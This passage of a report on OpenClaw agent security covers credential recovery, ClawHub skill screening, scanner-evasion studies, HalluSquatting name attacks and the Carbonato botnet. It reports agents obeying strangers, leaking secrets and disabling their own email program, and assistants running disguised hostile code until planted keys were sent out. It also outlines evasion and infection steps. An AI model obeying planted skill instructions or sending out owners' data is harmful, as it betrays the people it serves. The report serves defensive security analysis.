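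The owner's next step is to cancel every secret with the company that issued it, preferably from a different device. Deleting a model key from the agent's settings only removes the owner's copy, so they have to revoke the key on the model company's website. They can replace a Telegram token through BotFather, Telegram's service for managing bots, and remove the agent from WhatsApp's list of linked devices. For OAuth tokens, they should withdraw the agent's permission in the account's security settings, since a new password does not always cancel existing tokens.

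Owners can easily miss secrets outside the main credential files. They should search the transcripts and memory for keys and card numbers, and check old versions of any files under version control. Editing a file does not remove a key from its history, as digitalknk points out. Nobody can revoke a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, so a victim's only remedy is to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it. Unit 42 found a group of malicious skills that sent wallet keys to the attacker through Telegram.

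The owner then needs to check whether the thief changed the agent's instructions. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites experiments in which attackers planted lasting backdoors in an agent's workspace over several steps. The attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that were good at resisting a single malicious prompt. The owner should read the operating rules, persona and memory files in a text editor, ideally comparing them with a copy from before the theft. Asking the agent to check these files is unwise because the agent would load any planted instructions first. The owner should also check scheduled jobs, installed skills and the list of people allowed to message the agent.

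The last check in OpenClaw's recovery guide is an automated security audit. That may be enough if the thief only copied a token and the owner has canceled it. But if an outsider ran code on the machine, the owner can no longer trust an audit run there. The outsider may also have left a scheduled job, as some "auto-updater" skills did. It is safer to erase the machine or rent a new server, install the current version of OpenClaw, and copy over only the text files that the owner has read. The replacement keys should go only onto the new installation.

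## Repairs and marketplace screening, March to September 2026

OpenClaw's developers spent the spring and summer of 2026 repairing the program and building a screening system for ClawHub. The repairs worked better than the screening. An outside audit published in September found 24 flaws in the program's code, none of them critical. On ClawHub, criminals and researchers got malicious skills past the scanners, in one case with a trick that had been public for two months.

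### 1,309 reports in less than four months

In a post on the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger counted 1,309 security advisories on GitHub from January 10 to April 30. The maintainers published 535 of them, which means they accepted the flaw as real, and closed 746 as invalid. They published 14 of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw and closed the other 95. That is an acceptance rate of 13%, compared with 43% for all other reports.

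According to Steinberger, many of the bad reports described the program working as intended. Some complained that the agent runs commands or that plugins execute code, and others that someone who already has the token can misuse it. In January, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had stopped paying for reports of flaws after a similar flood of bad reports. OpenClaw was receiving about 12 reports a day, too many to treat each one as an emergency. Its maintainers wrote a security policy that defines expected behavior and cited it when closing reports.

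The figure of 746 therefore depends on the policy as well as the quality of the reports. It probably includes reports of successful prompt injection, which the project usually closes, but Steinberger does not say how many. The 535 published flaws are harder to dispute because the maintainers accepted them, at a rate of nearly five a day.

In mid-February, Fort wrote in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that millions of people were running OpenClaw but very few were auditing it. His security firm, AISLE, had used its own AI system to find 15 of the 73 flaws disclosed by then. It had also helped fix them, as Steinberger asks researchers to do.

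Over about the next ten weeks, the number of published flaws rose from 73 to 535, and the rate of publication rose from about two a day to more than six. Steinberger wrote that the number of incoming reports had fallen significantly as the program became harder to attack. Published flaws can rise while reports fall, because maintainers publish a flaw some time after they hear of it. But researchers may also have sent fewer reports because the maintainers were closing so many of them.

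The line between a real flaw and expected behavior is also less clear than Steinberger's examples suggest. GitLab lists a flaw that let a logged-in user read any file on the gateway's machine by misusing the browser tool's upload function, and the advisory rates it as high severity. But under OpenClaw's trust model, anyone who logs in counts as the owner and could normally read those files, so a stricter maintainer might have closed this report too.

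Some of the flaws were in safety features. GitLab describes one in the sandboxed browser, an isolated browser for the agent. OpenClaw controlled it through a local service that didn't require a login, much like the gateway in January. In April, the security firm Cyera disclosed four more flaws, which the maintainers have since fixed. clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) gives the worst a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. OpenClaw checked that a file the agent was writing would stay inside the sandbox, but an attacker could change the destination between the check and the write.

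clawspiral's figure of 245,000 exposed servers is doubtful. Censys counted 85,478 exposed panels that month, and the flaw with the score of 9.6 affected only owners who used that sandbox.

Valid reports kept arriving after Steinberger's count ended. One flaw, which the maintainers fixed in version 2026.6.5, let a less trusted user bypass the approval rules for commands on a paired computer, according to an entry from NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in the software it packages. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity.

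### The dispute over *Agents of Chaos*

In the same post, Steinberger complained that researchers had switched off OpenClaw's safeguards and presented the results as normal. He was objecting to the experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), where each agent had its own rented virtual machine, an email account and access to a Discord server. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive information, and one disabled its own email program to try to protect a secret. Some attacks failed, including an attempt to get an agent to help forge email.

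Steinberger is right about much of the setup. Shapira and colleagues gave the agents unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and put no limits on their tools. The February version of the paper already disclosed this in its description of the setup, before the acknowledgment that Steinberger says they added later. The virtual machines kept the agents away from anyone's personal computer but did not restrict what an agent could do to its own machine and accounts.

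Stricter settings would have prevented only some of the failures. OpenClaw's sandbox might have contained a destructive command, but it would not stop an agent from forwarding an email to a stranger if the owner had given it a mailbox and permission to send. The agents also accepted messages from strangers, which OpenClaw warns owners against, and this probably mattered more. Shapira and colleagues allowed it deliberately because they expected agents in public use to meet hostile people. Their results are good evidence about agents in shared chats, but much weaker evidence about agents that only their owners can message.

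The maintainers could make the defaults stricter, but they say in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* that users complained about tighter restrictions on the agent's workspace. Steinberger says there that it is hard to make a default both convenient and safe enough.

### How ClawHub screens a skill

ClawHub had almost no screening when the ClawHavoc campaign began in January. ClawHub added VirusTotal scans in February and other checks over the following months. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, describes the screening system as it stood on May 31. Koc and Erichsen work for the OpenClaw Foundation, and their co-authors work for NVIDIA, which supplies one of the scanners.

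A new skill goes through these steps:

1. ClawHub accepts only certain types of file and refuses compiled programs and archives.
2. VirusTotal runs the files through about 70 antivirus engines and looks up the reputation of any web addresses. It also has a language model read the code.
3. A static analyzer, which reads files without running them, searches for suspicious patterns such as dangerous commands or exposed keys.
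4. NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines the instructions and the abilities the skill asks for, partly with a language model. It looks for risks such as a skill that wants more access than its task requires.
5. ClawScan, a review by another language model, weighs these results together with information about the publisher and the skill's history. It labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.
6. ClawHub produces a "skill card" that describes the skill for owners.

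ClawHub blocks downloads of skills it labels malicious. The designers proposed a seventh step, a digital signature on each approved skill, but had not built it by the end of May.

### Scanners that rarely agree

Koc and colleagues collected scan results for 67,453 skills. ClawScan labeled 61.9% of them clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one of the three scanners, 81.9% were flagged by just one, and only 468 skills were flagged by all three.

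| Scanner | Skills flagged, of 67,453 | Flagged among the 206 labeled malicious |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 |
| Static analyzer | 4,434 (6.6%) | 26 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 (48.7%) | 14 |

Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different dangers. VirusTotal is good at recognizing malware in bundled files, and SkillSpector at spotting skills that could do damage through the access they request. A marketplace that relied on only one would therefore miss dangers the other could catch.

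This is plausible, but the figure of 14 out of 206 is poor evidence for it. The paper reports that 192 of the 206 malicious skills had no SkillSpector result, and it counts these as "not flagged". SkillSpector flagged all 14 malicious skills for which it had a result, and the data cannot show how it would have done on the others.

The study also does not measure how often the scanners are right. Its labels come from ClawScan, a language model that receives the scanners' results before assigning a label. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating the labels as the truth. ClawScan labeled 206 skills malicious, while *From Instructions to Exploits* had confirmed 627 in April. ClawHub may have removed many of those before May 31, or ClawScan may have missed them.

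### The cost of false alarms

ClawHub had about 124 suspicious skills for every malicious one. Koc and colleagues intend the suspicious label as advice to review a skill before trusting it, not as an accusation. One skill with this label, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls Roku televisions. It was genuine, but it also accepted commands through Telegram without properly disclosing this or making clear who could send them. Owners would want to know that, but they will probably start to ignore a warning that appears on more than a third of the marketplace, just as people click through permission prompts.

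Warnings also take up moderators' time. Steinberger reported that the team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in one month of the spring. About 460 of them, roughly two thirds, were requests for a new scan from authors who objected to a suspicious label. He describes these labels as mistakes but does not say how many the new scans overturned. Even if all these authors were right, 460 would not be the total number of false alarms, because most people with a suspicious label apparently did not appeal.

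### Five malicious skills that stayed available

In June, Unit 42 reported five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, which it found in an investigation from February to May. Two appeared on May 17 and posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView. They used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, with a new server and a different infostealer for Macs. ClawHub's checks passed one and had given no verdict on the other. This was a poor result because the trick was in plain view and more than 300 skills had used it in the winter.

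A third skill carried the Mac malware from the original campaign. Its publisher had added 22 megabytes of filler to the file because many scanners skip very large files. The security firm JFrog had publicly described this skill in March, but in mid-May VirusTotal still rated it clean and owners could still download it.

The other two contained no conventional malware. One gave financial advice to people in China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and instructed the agent to use referral links that earn the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The other had agents put cryptocurrency into a shared wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator could buy the token cheaply first and sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

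OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the count of five doesn't show how much the screening missed. It also doesn't say how many people installed the five skills.

### Skills made to fool the scanners

Researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits wrote four malicious skills to see whether scanners would stop them. They tried ClawHub's system, a scanner from Cisco, and three others that serve the marketplace skills.sh. According to Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution*, every scanner let through the skills meant for it. Three of the skills took less than an hour in total to devise and build. The fourth took a few hours because its wording needed trial and error.

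Only one of the four was aimed at ClawHub. It put a very long blank stretch before the harmful code. ClawHub's own model received a shortened version of the file that ended before the code began, and the blank stretch seemed to confuse VirusTotal's model. JFrog had described a similar filler trick in March. The other three hid instructions in a document, put harmful behavior in compiled code that did not match the readable version, or explained a dangerous setting so reasonably that the scanner's model accepted it. ClawHub's limits on file types should block the compiled code, and Trail of Bits credits the marketplace for those limits.

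One test skill can show that a determined attacker could get through, but not how often. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, using 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub. They built a tool called SkillCloak to disguise the skills without removing the harmful part, then ran eight scanners on the original and disguised versions. Two scanners that rely heavily on language models were expensive to run, so the researchers tested them on a random sample of 100 skills.

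SkillCloak has two methods. The first rewrites or moves whatever triggers a scanner's rules and rescans the skill until nothing does. This got past most of the rule-based scanners more than 80% of the time. The second packs the whole skill into a part of the folder that the scanner does not read and leaves a harmless one for it to scan. When the agent uses the skill, it unpacks the original. Each scanner missed more than 90% of the packed skills that it had caught before packing.

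Ji and colleagues also disguised ordinary skills, and agents performed about as well with them as with the originals, so an owner might not notice anything wrong. The eight scanners did not include ClawHub's own screening, and ClawHub's rule against archives and compiled files might stop some packed skills, so the 90% figure doesn't directly apply to ClawHub. The attacker in this test could also read each scanner's rules, which is realistic for open-source scanners but less so for VirusTotal's.

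### Watching, signing and restricting

An attacker can keep changing how a skill looks, without changing what it does, until it passes a scanner that reads files before installation. To keep costs down, the scanner has to skip or shorten some files, and the attacker can learn which ones. The scanner also cannot read instructions that the skill downloads after installation.

Attackers find it harder to disguise what a skill does. To steal a key, a skill has to open the file that contains it and send the contents somewhere. Ji and colleagues built a second tool, SkillDetonate, which watches for this while an agent uses the skill on an isolated test machine. The agent also carries out any new instructions the skill unpacks. When the skill tries to read a sensitive file, SkillDetonate supplies a unique label instead of the real contents, then follows the label through other programs and the agent's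 conversation. It reports the skill if data carrying the label goes to an unapproved address, or if the skill writes files where it shouldn't.

SkillDetonate detected 97% of the malicious skills in an artificial benchmark and 87% of 622 real ones. Disguising the skills made little difference to its detection rates. Cisco's scanner detected 98.6% of the same real skills in their original form, but only 10.1% after SkillCloak had rewritten them.

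SkillDetonate takes about two and a half minutes to test a skill, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. Testing all 67,453 skills once would take about 2,900 hours of computer time. That is feasible if many machines share the work, but ClawHub would have to test each skill again whenever it was updated. SkillDetonate also wrongly flagged harmless skills in 3 of 150 tests (2%). Malicious skills are rare, and if they make up 1% of ClawHub, that error rate would produce more than two false alarms for every malicious skill caught. There would still be far fewer false alarms than the 25,504 suspicious labels in May.

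When SkillDetonate missed a real skill, it was usually because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not follow it during the test. The agent might follow it on another day or with another model. SkillDetonate would probably also miss the financial adviser skill that Unit 42 found, because it fetched a public list and stole nothing.

A digital signature would show who approved or published a skill and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the skill was safe. It would let owners stay on a version they had checked, and would make bans more effective if publishers also had to prove their identity. Trail of Bits recommends keeping to a fixed version and getting skills from a small collection that someone trustworthy has selected. It advises against using public marketplaces for agents in sensitive settings.

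Restricting a skill's permissions would limit the damage even if every check failed. A weather skill, however well disguised, cannot steal keys from a file it cannot open. But a skill on OpenClaw can do everything the agent can, and much of an agent's appeal comes from its broad access.

Restrictions also do not stop every attack. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a study from October, tested attacks that plant harmful text in an agent's instruction files, memory or skills. The attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on average against OpenClaw, and more than half the time against NemoClaw, a security-focused system that NVIDIA helped develop. The test cases came from an automated search for successful attacks, so an ordinary attacker would probably do worse. Attacks on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, succeeded a little over 20% of the time, but Claude Code was also less able to do useful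 work in the tests.

### The September audit

Trail of Bits, whose researchers had advised against using ClawHub for sensitive work, also audited OpenClaw's code as part of a program that OpenAI pays for. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers check each finding before it reaches a project's maintainers, then help write and test the repair. This avoids the flood of unchecked reports that Steinberger had complained about. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the engineers found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the program's first week, in June.

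ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarizes the project's own announcement, reports that auditors confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw. Two were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low, and none was critical. The maintainers fixed everything that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. The latter is a long-term support release for people who want fixes without new features.

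OpenAI, the program's sponsor, has employed OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, since February. That is a reason for some caution, but Trail of Bits had shown it was willing to criticize the project in public. The absence of critical findings is encouraging, given that OpenClaw's maintainers had accepted 14 critical reports by the end of April.

Some of the 24 flaws had similar causes to earlier ones. In some cases, OpenClaw checked one thing and then acted on another, as in the sandbox flaw that Cyera disclosed in April. In others, a long-running task kept its access after the owner had withdrawn it, much like the April flaw that let replaced gateway tokens keep working. The maintainers fixed individual flaws quickly, but the same kinds of mistake kept appearing elsewhere in a large and fast-changing program.

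A code audit also misses much of what makes these agents easy to hijack. When an agent follows a skill's instruction to upload a file, this may involve no flaw in OpenClaw.

### OpenClaw 2.0

The maintainers released version 2026.8.1, which they call OpenClaw 2.0, on August 30. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) reports that it contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted, from 933 contributors, more than half of them new to the project. The release included the fixes from the audit, but so much new code probably also introduced new flaws. ClawBeat does not specify which version the auditors examined, so their findings may not cover all of this release.

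Some of the changes should prevent hijacks. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the gateway had required a login since January, and that the new setup process also stops a network installation without one before changing anything on the machine. Other changes give an intruder more to find. Setup searches the computer for the owner's existing AI accounts and keys, and saves the one that OpenClaw will use. To start faster, the control panel keeps an unencrypted copy of part of the conversation in the owner's browser. Several people can now share a session, but OpenClaw warns that the sharing controls are not a security boundary.

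Version 2.0 left the sandbox off by default, and the stored keys remain a weak point. OpenClaw's advice to encrypt the whole disk suggests that the program does not encrypt its key database. The October release summary in OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* lists full backups and a way to find installed skills among the main changes, but does not mention sandboxing or encryption.

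## July 2026: names that agents get wrong as a way to recruit them

An attacker who wants to hijack many agents normally has to scan for open panels or persuade owners to choose a malicious skill. In July 2026, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit described a method that requires neither. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent told to install a popular skill often requests a name from the marketplace that nobody has registered, and that different models produce the same wrong name. If an attacker registers that name first, the agent installs the attacker's skill, and the owner thinks it is the one they requested.

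Typosquatting is an older version of this trick, in which an attacker registers a misspelled web address and waits for people to mistype the real one. Here the language model makes the mistake. Spira and colleagues call the attack HalluSquatting, after "hallucination", the usual word for a plausible detail that a model invents. It has five steps:

1. The attacker picks a popular skill, asks several models to install it many times, and notes the wrong names they produce.
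2. The attacker registers the most common wrong name and publishes a malicious skill under it.
3. An owner asks their agent to install the popular skill.
4. The agent turns the request into the wrong name and downloads the attacker's skill.
5. The owner asks the agent to use the skill, and the agent follows its instructions with all its usual permissions.

The attacker doesn't need to contact the victims or know who they are.

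### Two reasons for the wrong names

Each ClawHub skill in the study had a display title for people to read and a registered name for the install command. An agent has to work out the registered name from the title, and Spira and colleagues found two ways this goes wrong.

The agent sometimes drops a word from a skill's name, most often "skill", so "skill-example" becomes "example". The agent reads ClawHub's installation guide with every install request, and "skill" appears throughout the guide, so the model seems to treat the word as filler.

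Spira and colleagues tested this explanation on six chat models outside any agent. They attached the guide and asked what command an assistant should run to install a certain skill. The models gave the shortened name in 48 of 60 answers. When the researchers replaced the word "skill" throughout the guide, the count fell to 17. The guide therefore seems to cause most of these errors, although Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong name in all ten of its answers with either version. Without the guide, the models no longer produced that name, but most invented other install commands, some of which an attacker could also exploit.

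In other cases the display title differs from the registered name. When an owner copies the title from the marketplace page and gives it to the agent, the agent typically joins the words with hyphens. The resulting name may be unregistered, in which case anyone can claim it.

Searching the marketplace doesn't always help. Three of the skills had Chinese documentation, and English searches for them did not return the genuine skill in the top ten results. The researchers' copy, which had an English name, came first each time and scored more than twice as high as the next result.

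### The install trials

Spira and colleagues ran ten trials by hand for each combination of agent, model and skill. Each trial used a fresh agent with default settings and no memory, and the request was "install" followed by the skill's title. The researchers published only harmless copies of the genuine skills under the false names, so a stranger who installed one by mistake would still get a working skill. They removed the copies afterwards.

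The first experiment used a skill that checks other skills for danger and ranked second on ClawHub at the time. OpenClaw never installed the right skill in 40 trials with four models. In 38 trials it chose the same unregistered name, and in the other two, both with Opus 4.6, it installed a different existing skill. Owners who want this skill are presumably more careful than most, but their care would not have protected them.

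The second experiment tested 14 skills with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenClaw chose a name that an attacker could have registered in 127 of 140 trials (91%) and the correct name in the other 13. The third experiment compared OpenClaw with ZeroClaw, a rewrite in another programming language, and NanoClaw, a small version that runs in a container. ZeroClaw and NanoClaw can install skills from ClawHub if the owner adds ClawHub's client program. Across three skills, the three agents chose a name that an attacker could have registered in 85 of 90 trials.

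The 91% error rate applies to the 14 skills that Spira and colleagues chose for their names, not to ClawHub as a whole. Seven had names containing a word that agents tend to drop, and the other seven had titles that did not match their registered names. ClawHub had more than 56,000 skills, and they did not estimate how many had either problem. Agents might install a skill with a plain, matching name correctly every time.

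The trials were also few. A result of 38 out of 40 is consistent with a true rate from about 83% to 99%, and 10 out of 10 with any rate above about 69%. But even the lower rates would be high enough for an attacker.

### From a wrong name to running code

To see what a malicious skill could do, Spira and colleagues added hostile code to a skill on their own test machine. One version copied the conversation between owner and agent to the researchers' server. The other opened a reverse shell, as the Polymarket skill had done.

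Copying the conversation worked in every trial once the skill was installed. ZeroClaw blocked the command that the skill used to send data, so the agent opened the owner's browser at the researchers' address, with the conversation and the agent's memories in the link. The results for the reverse shell were more mixed:

| Agent and model | Installed the false-name skill | Opened the reverse shell | Combined rate |
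|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| ZeroClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

GPT-5.4 Codex was the only model that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused. The Claude models ran the disguised code every time.

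Spira and colleagues calculated these results, which they call end-to-end, by measuring the two stages separately and multiplying the rates. The installation trials used the harmless copy from ClawHub, and the reverse shell trials used a hostile version that never left the test machine. No trial covered the whole attack, from an owner's request through the public marketplace to a hijacked computer.

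### The same mistake in coding assistants

Coding assistants make a similar mistake with repositories, the project folders that developers share on GitHub. A developer usually asks for a project by name, but the download address also includes the owner's account name, which the assistant has to supply.

Spira and colleagues asked six models for the download commands of ten popular projects from 2025, making 6,000 requests in all. The models named the wrong account 92% of the time. For five famous projects from 2013 to 2018, the error rate was 0.9%, probably because the older projects were in the models' training data and most of the newer ones were not. This helps attackers, because projects that are suddenly in demand are often missing from that data. In 27% of the requests for new projects, the model named an account that did not exist and anyone could have registered.

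The researchers then tried the full attack on six coding assistants, using one project and 20 trials for each setup. It succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials, with the highest rate on Windsurf. Some assistants read the project's instructions and ran the hostile script immediately, while others did so only after a follow-up question, such as how to run the project. In one case, an assistant fixed an error in the researchers' script and kept running it until it had sent out the planted keys.

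Some assistants avoided wrong names by searching the web first. Cursor's command-line tool found the right project 93% of the time when it searched, and was wrong 99% of the time when it didn't. Whether it searched depended on both the model and the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told to "clone" the main test project, but usually did when asked to print the command. Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite, so developers can't rely on careful phrasing for protection.

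### How many agents one false name might reach

How many agents a false name reaches depends on how many owners ask for the genuine skill by name, which nobody has measured. Spira and colleagues report 212,000 installs for the safety-checking skill, but this is probably its number of downloads. An April copy of the marketplace page for the skill's publisher, spclaudehome, shows 52,300 downloads and only 841 installs.

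The download count probably overstates the number of owners, as it did for ClawHavoc. The install count is probably too low because, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, the marketplace records an install only when a logged-in user runs its command-line tool with reporting turned on.

Many owners may also avoid the problem by copying exact instructions. In April, the marketplace page for a harmless copy published by Stav Cohen, one of the paper's authors, had a ready-made request with both the publisher and the registered name. If an owner pasted such a request from the genuine skill's page, the agent would not have to guess either one.

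The estimate below is therefore only an illustration.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who install the skill | 841 | 10,000 | 212,000 | Low: installs counted in April. Middle: assumed, as explained below. High: assumes each download is a different owner |
| Share who ask by name | 10% | 30% | 50% | Assumed |
| Requests that lead to the false name | 95% | 95% | 95% | Measured, 38 of 40 trials |
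| Agents that then run the hostile code | 40% | 88% | 100% | Measured: lowest, average and highest rates for the reverse shell |
| **Agents reached** | **about 30** | **about 2,500** | **about 100,000** | |

At April's ratio of installs to downloads, 212,000 downloads would mean about 3,400 installs. The counter misses many installs, so the middle estimate assumes that the true number is three times as high.

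All three cases also assume that ClawHub doesn't block the skill, that every owner uses it, and that it stays online for as long as the genuine skill took to reach its numbers. That is up to four months, since ClawHub launched in January. If ClawHub removed the false skill after a week, the middle estimate would fall to about 150 agents.

The high case is not realistic. ClawHub had just over 180,000 users in total in the spring, according to slides from a workshop at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. That is fewer than the number of owners assumed in this case for a single skill.

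By April 28 the harmless copy had about 2,800 downloads but only ten recorded installs, and the researchers' own trials may account for all ten. Routine copying of the whole catalogue would account for only a small part of the downloads, since the KTH slides give 1.2 million downloads for more than 58,800 skills, an average of about 20 each. Some downloads may have come from strangers' agents that got the name wrong, and others from people who found the copy through search. The paper does not give the number of strangers who installed the copies, which would have been the best measure of the attack's reach.

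Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports on a separate test by the security firm AIR. AIR published a harmless fake skill and says it reached 26,000 agents. The test showed a weakness in how scanners check skills, not in how agents choose names.

### How close this comes to a botnet

Some press coverage claimed more than the experiments showed. Cawley (2026), in *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked*, wrote of "new massive botnets". SecurityWeek's *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* was more careful, noting that a botnet's size would depend on how often AI tools produce the attacker's chosen name.

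Spira and colleagues demonstrated a way that a botnet operator could recruit agents. Registering one name could bring in many of them with no extra work for each victim. But the researchers hijacked only their own test machines, and did not direct a group of them from one server. A reverse shell also closes when the machine restarts, so an operator would need to install one of the many existing malware programs that reconnect and take commands sent to many machines at once.

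The largest untested step is getting the hostile skill past ClawHub's screening. ClawHub told the researchers that registering a false name is not enough, because its checks block malicious releases. OpenClaw's *Publishing*, as of June, says that a new release can't be found in search or installed until it passes those checks. Screening is a real obstacle, but Unit 42 had found malicious skills that got through the screening that spring.

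An attacker could also start with a harmless copy, as the researchers did, and make it malicious later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that by August criminals were already cloning existing skills and later adding code to steal credentials. The article does not say that they used names that agents get wrong.

A false-name skill would also be easy to shut down once somebody noticed it. ClawHub could stop all further recruitment through that name by deleting one listing, although this would not remove malware from machines that had already installed the skill.

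### Defenses and the vendors' replies

Spira and colleagues' main proposal for developers is to make agents search for the correct name before downloading anything. This works well for GitHub projects. A January version of Cursor's command-line tool got the main test project's name wrong in 65% to 75% of trials, depending on the wording of the request. An April version with the same model got it wrong in about 6% of trials when asked to clone the project, but in 90% when asked to print the command.

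Searching is less reliable on ClawHub because a fake skill can be the best match. In November, OpenClaw's *HTTP API* still said that a skill whose name or title closely matches the search can outrank a much more popular one.

Spira and colleagues suggest that marketplaces forbid two owners from using the same project name. GitHub could hardly do this, since developers routinely keep copies of other people's projects under their own accounts. Their more practical suggestion is that marketplaces find the likely wrong names for popular skills, reserve them, and redirect them to the genuine skills. Marketplaces would have to repeat the tests regularly, because new models may make different mistakes.

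The researchers reported the problem to vendors between February and May, before publishing. Most replied that they were not responsible for fixing it. GitHub wrote that creating a repository under an available name is expected behavior. Cursor, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI closed the reports because their bug bounty rules exclude prompt injection or errors in a model's output. Google filed a bug without promising a fix, and Cline, which also makes a coding assistant, said it would consider warnings or other safeguards.

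NanoClaw's developers replied that the hostile code had stayed inside the agent's container, as intended. This containment protects the rest of the computer, but the container holds the agent's keys and conversations. A hijacked container with an internet connection could also still be used in a botnet.

OpenClaw closed the report on the grounds that a trusted operator had installed the skill. This is unconvincing, because the operator had asked for a different skill. ClawHub gave the most useful reply. It agreed that wrong names are a risk and said it was considering reserving the riskiest names, checking new names that closely resemble existing ones, and making agents search and verify before they install.

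### What had changed by December 2026

In May, OpenClaw's documentation showed an install command that took only a skill's registered name. By July, the command also included the publisher's name. By September, the page for spclaudehome's safety-checking skill displayed a complete install command with the publisher's name, so an owner who copied it did not depend on the model's guess. In October, OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* described a trust check that runs before a download and refuses releases marked as malicious.

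These changes make the original attack harder, because the documented install command no longer works with a skill name alone. But according to the November documentation, different publishers can use the same skill name. The agent therefore has to get the publisher right too, and the models were bad at guessing who owned a project on GitHub.

Much depends on the agent's instructions. Tessl's *clawhub*, a September copy of the guide included with OpenClaw, tells the agent to verify a skill and get the owner's approval before installing it. Approval helps only if the owner knows who the genuine publisher is, and the guide's examples still used skill names without a publisher.

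By August, ClawHub had a way to reserve names, but only on request. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* describes a form for asking staff to reserve or redirect a name. Before making a request, a skill's publisher would have to discover which wrong names agents produce.

Publisher names can also mislead. OffSeq's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* describes plugins that unrelated accounts had published under official-looking names, including OpenClaw's own. The plugins were found in June, and ClawHub changed its system after the disclosure.

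Wrong names can also come from outside the marketplace. In August, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had found unclaimed names in files written for AI tools to read on 120 web domains. An agent that followed those files could install whatever an attacker had registered under one of those names, and changes to ClawHub would not prevent that.

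By December, OpenClaw and ClawHub had partly fixed the fault. Spira and colleagues tested a March version of OpenClaw, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of their trials with the new install command.

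## Botnets built around AI agents, July to September 2026

In 2026, researchers described two botnets whose operators handed much of their work to an AI agent. The operators of the first, Carbonato, broke into servers by ordinary means and installed their own agent there. The operator of the second kept the agent on his own infrastructure and used it to manage eight office computers. Neither botnet was made up of agents that owners had set up for themselves, so neither was the takeover that people feared, in which an outsider seizes thousands of agents that already hold their owners' mail, keys and contacts.

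### How ThreatDown found Carbonato

In August 2026, the security company ThreatDown found a criminal group's Docker registry, a server that stores the packaged programs that Docker runs as containers. The criminals had left it without a login since at least May. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) reports that the researchers copied 4.3 gigabytes from it in one day, without changing anything on the server. The packages dated from October 2024 to August 2026 and came from two linked operations. One distributed cryptocurrency wallet apps with hidden malicious code, and the other was the botnet.

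The researchers had the operators' own software, which is strong evidence of what the Carbonato botnet was built to do but much weaker evidence of how many machines it reached. Neither The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026) nor Antipov's more detailed Russian account, *Carbonato захватывает Docker-серверы через Telegram. Для взлома даже не нужны уязвимости* (2026), gives the number of victims, so the botnet could have had a dozen members or several thousand.

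The botnet was still running when ThreatDown last checked. According to Antipov, six of the operators' seven known registries and the server that connected the botnet to a language model were online on September 3. Some clues point to Costa Rica, including a time zone in the configuration files and the network where the infected machines' connections meet. ThreatDown did not consider any single clue enough to identify the operators.

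### From an open Docker service to an agent

Carbonato does not need a software flaw. It looks for servers whose Docker control service accepts commands from other machines without a login. This is a different mistake from publishing a container's port, which exposed some OpenClaw panels in January. Someone who can reach the control service can start any container they like, including one with full access to the host machine. Carbonato then proceeds as follows:

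1. It starts such a container and uses it to run commands on the host with administrator rights.
2. A script opens an outgoing connection to a relay in Costa Rica, adds the operators' login key and announces the new machine on Telegram.
3. The malware disguises itself as part of the operating system and creates scheduled jobs that restart it after a reboot or a partial cleanup.
4. Every five minutes, the infected machine searches nearby network addresses for more open Docker services and repeats the break-in on any it finds.
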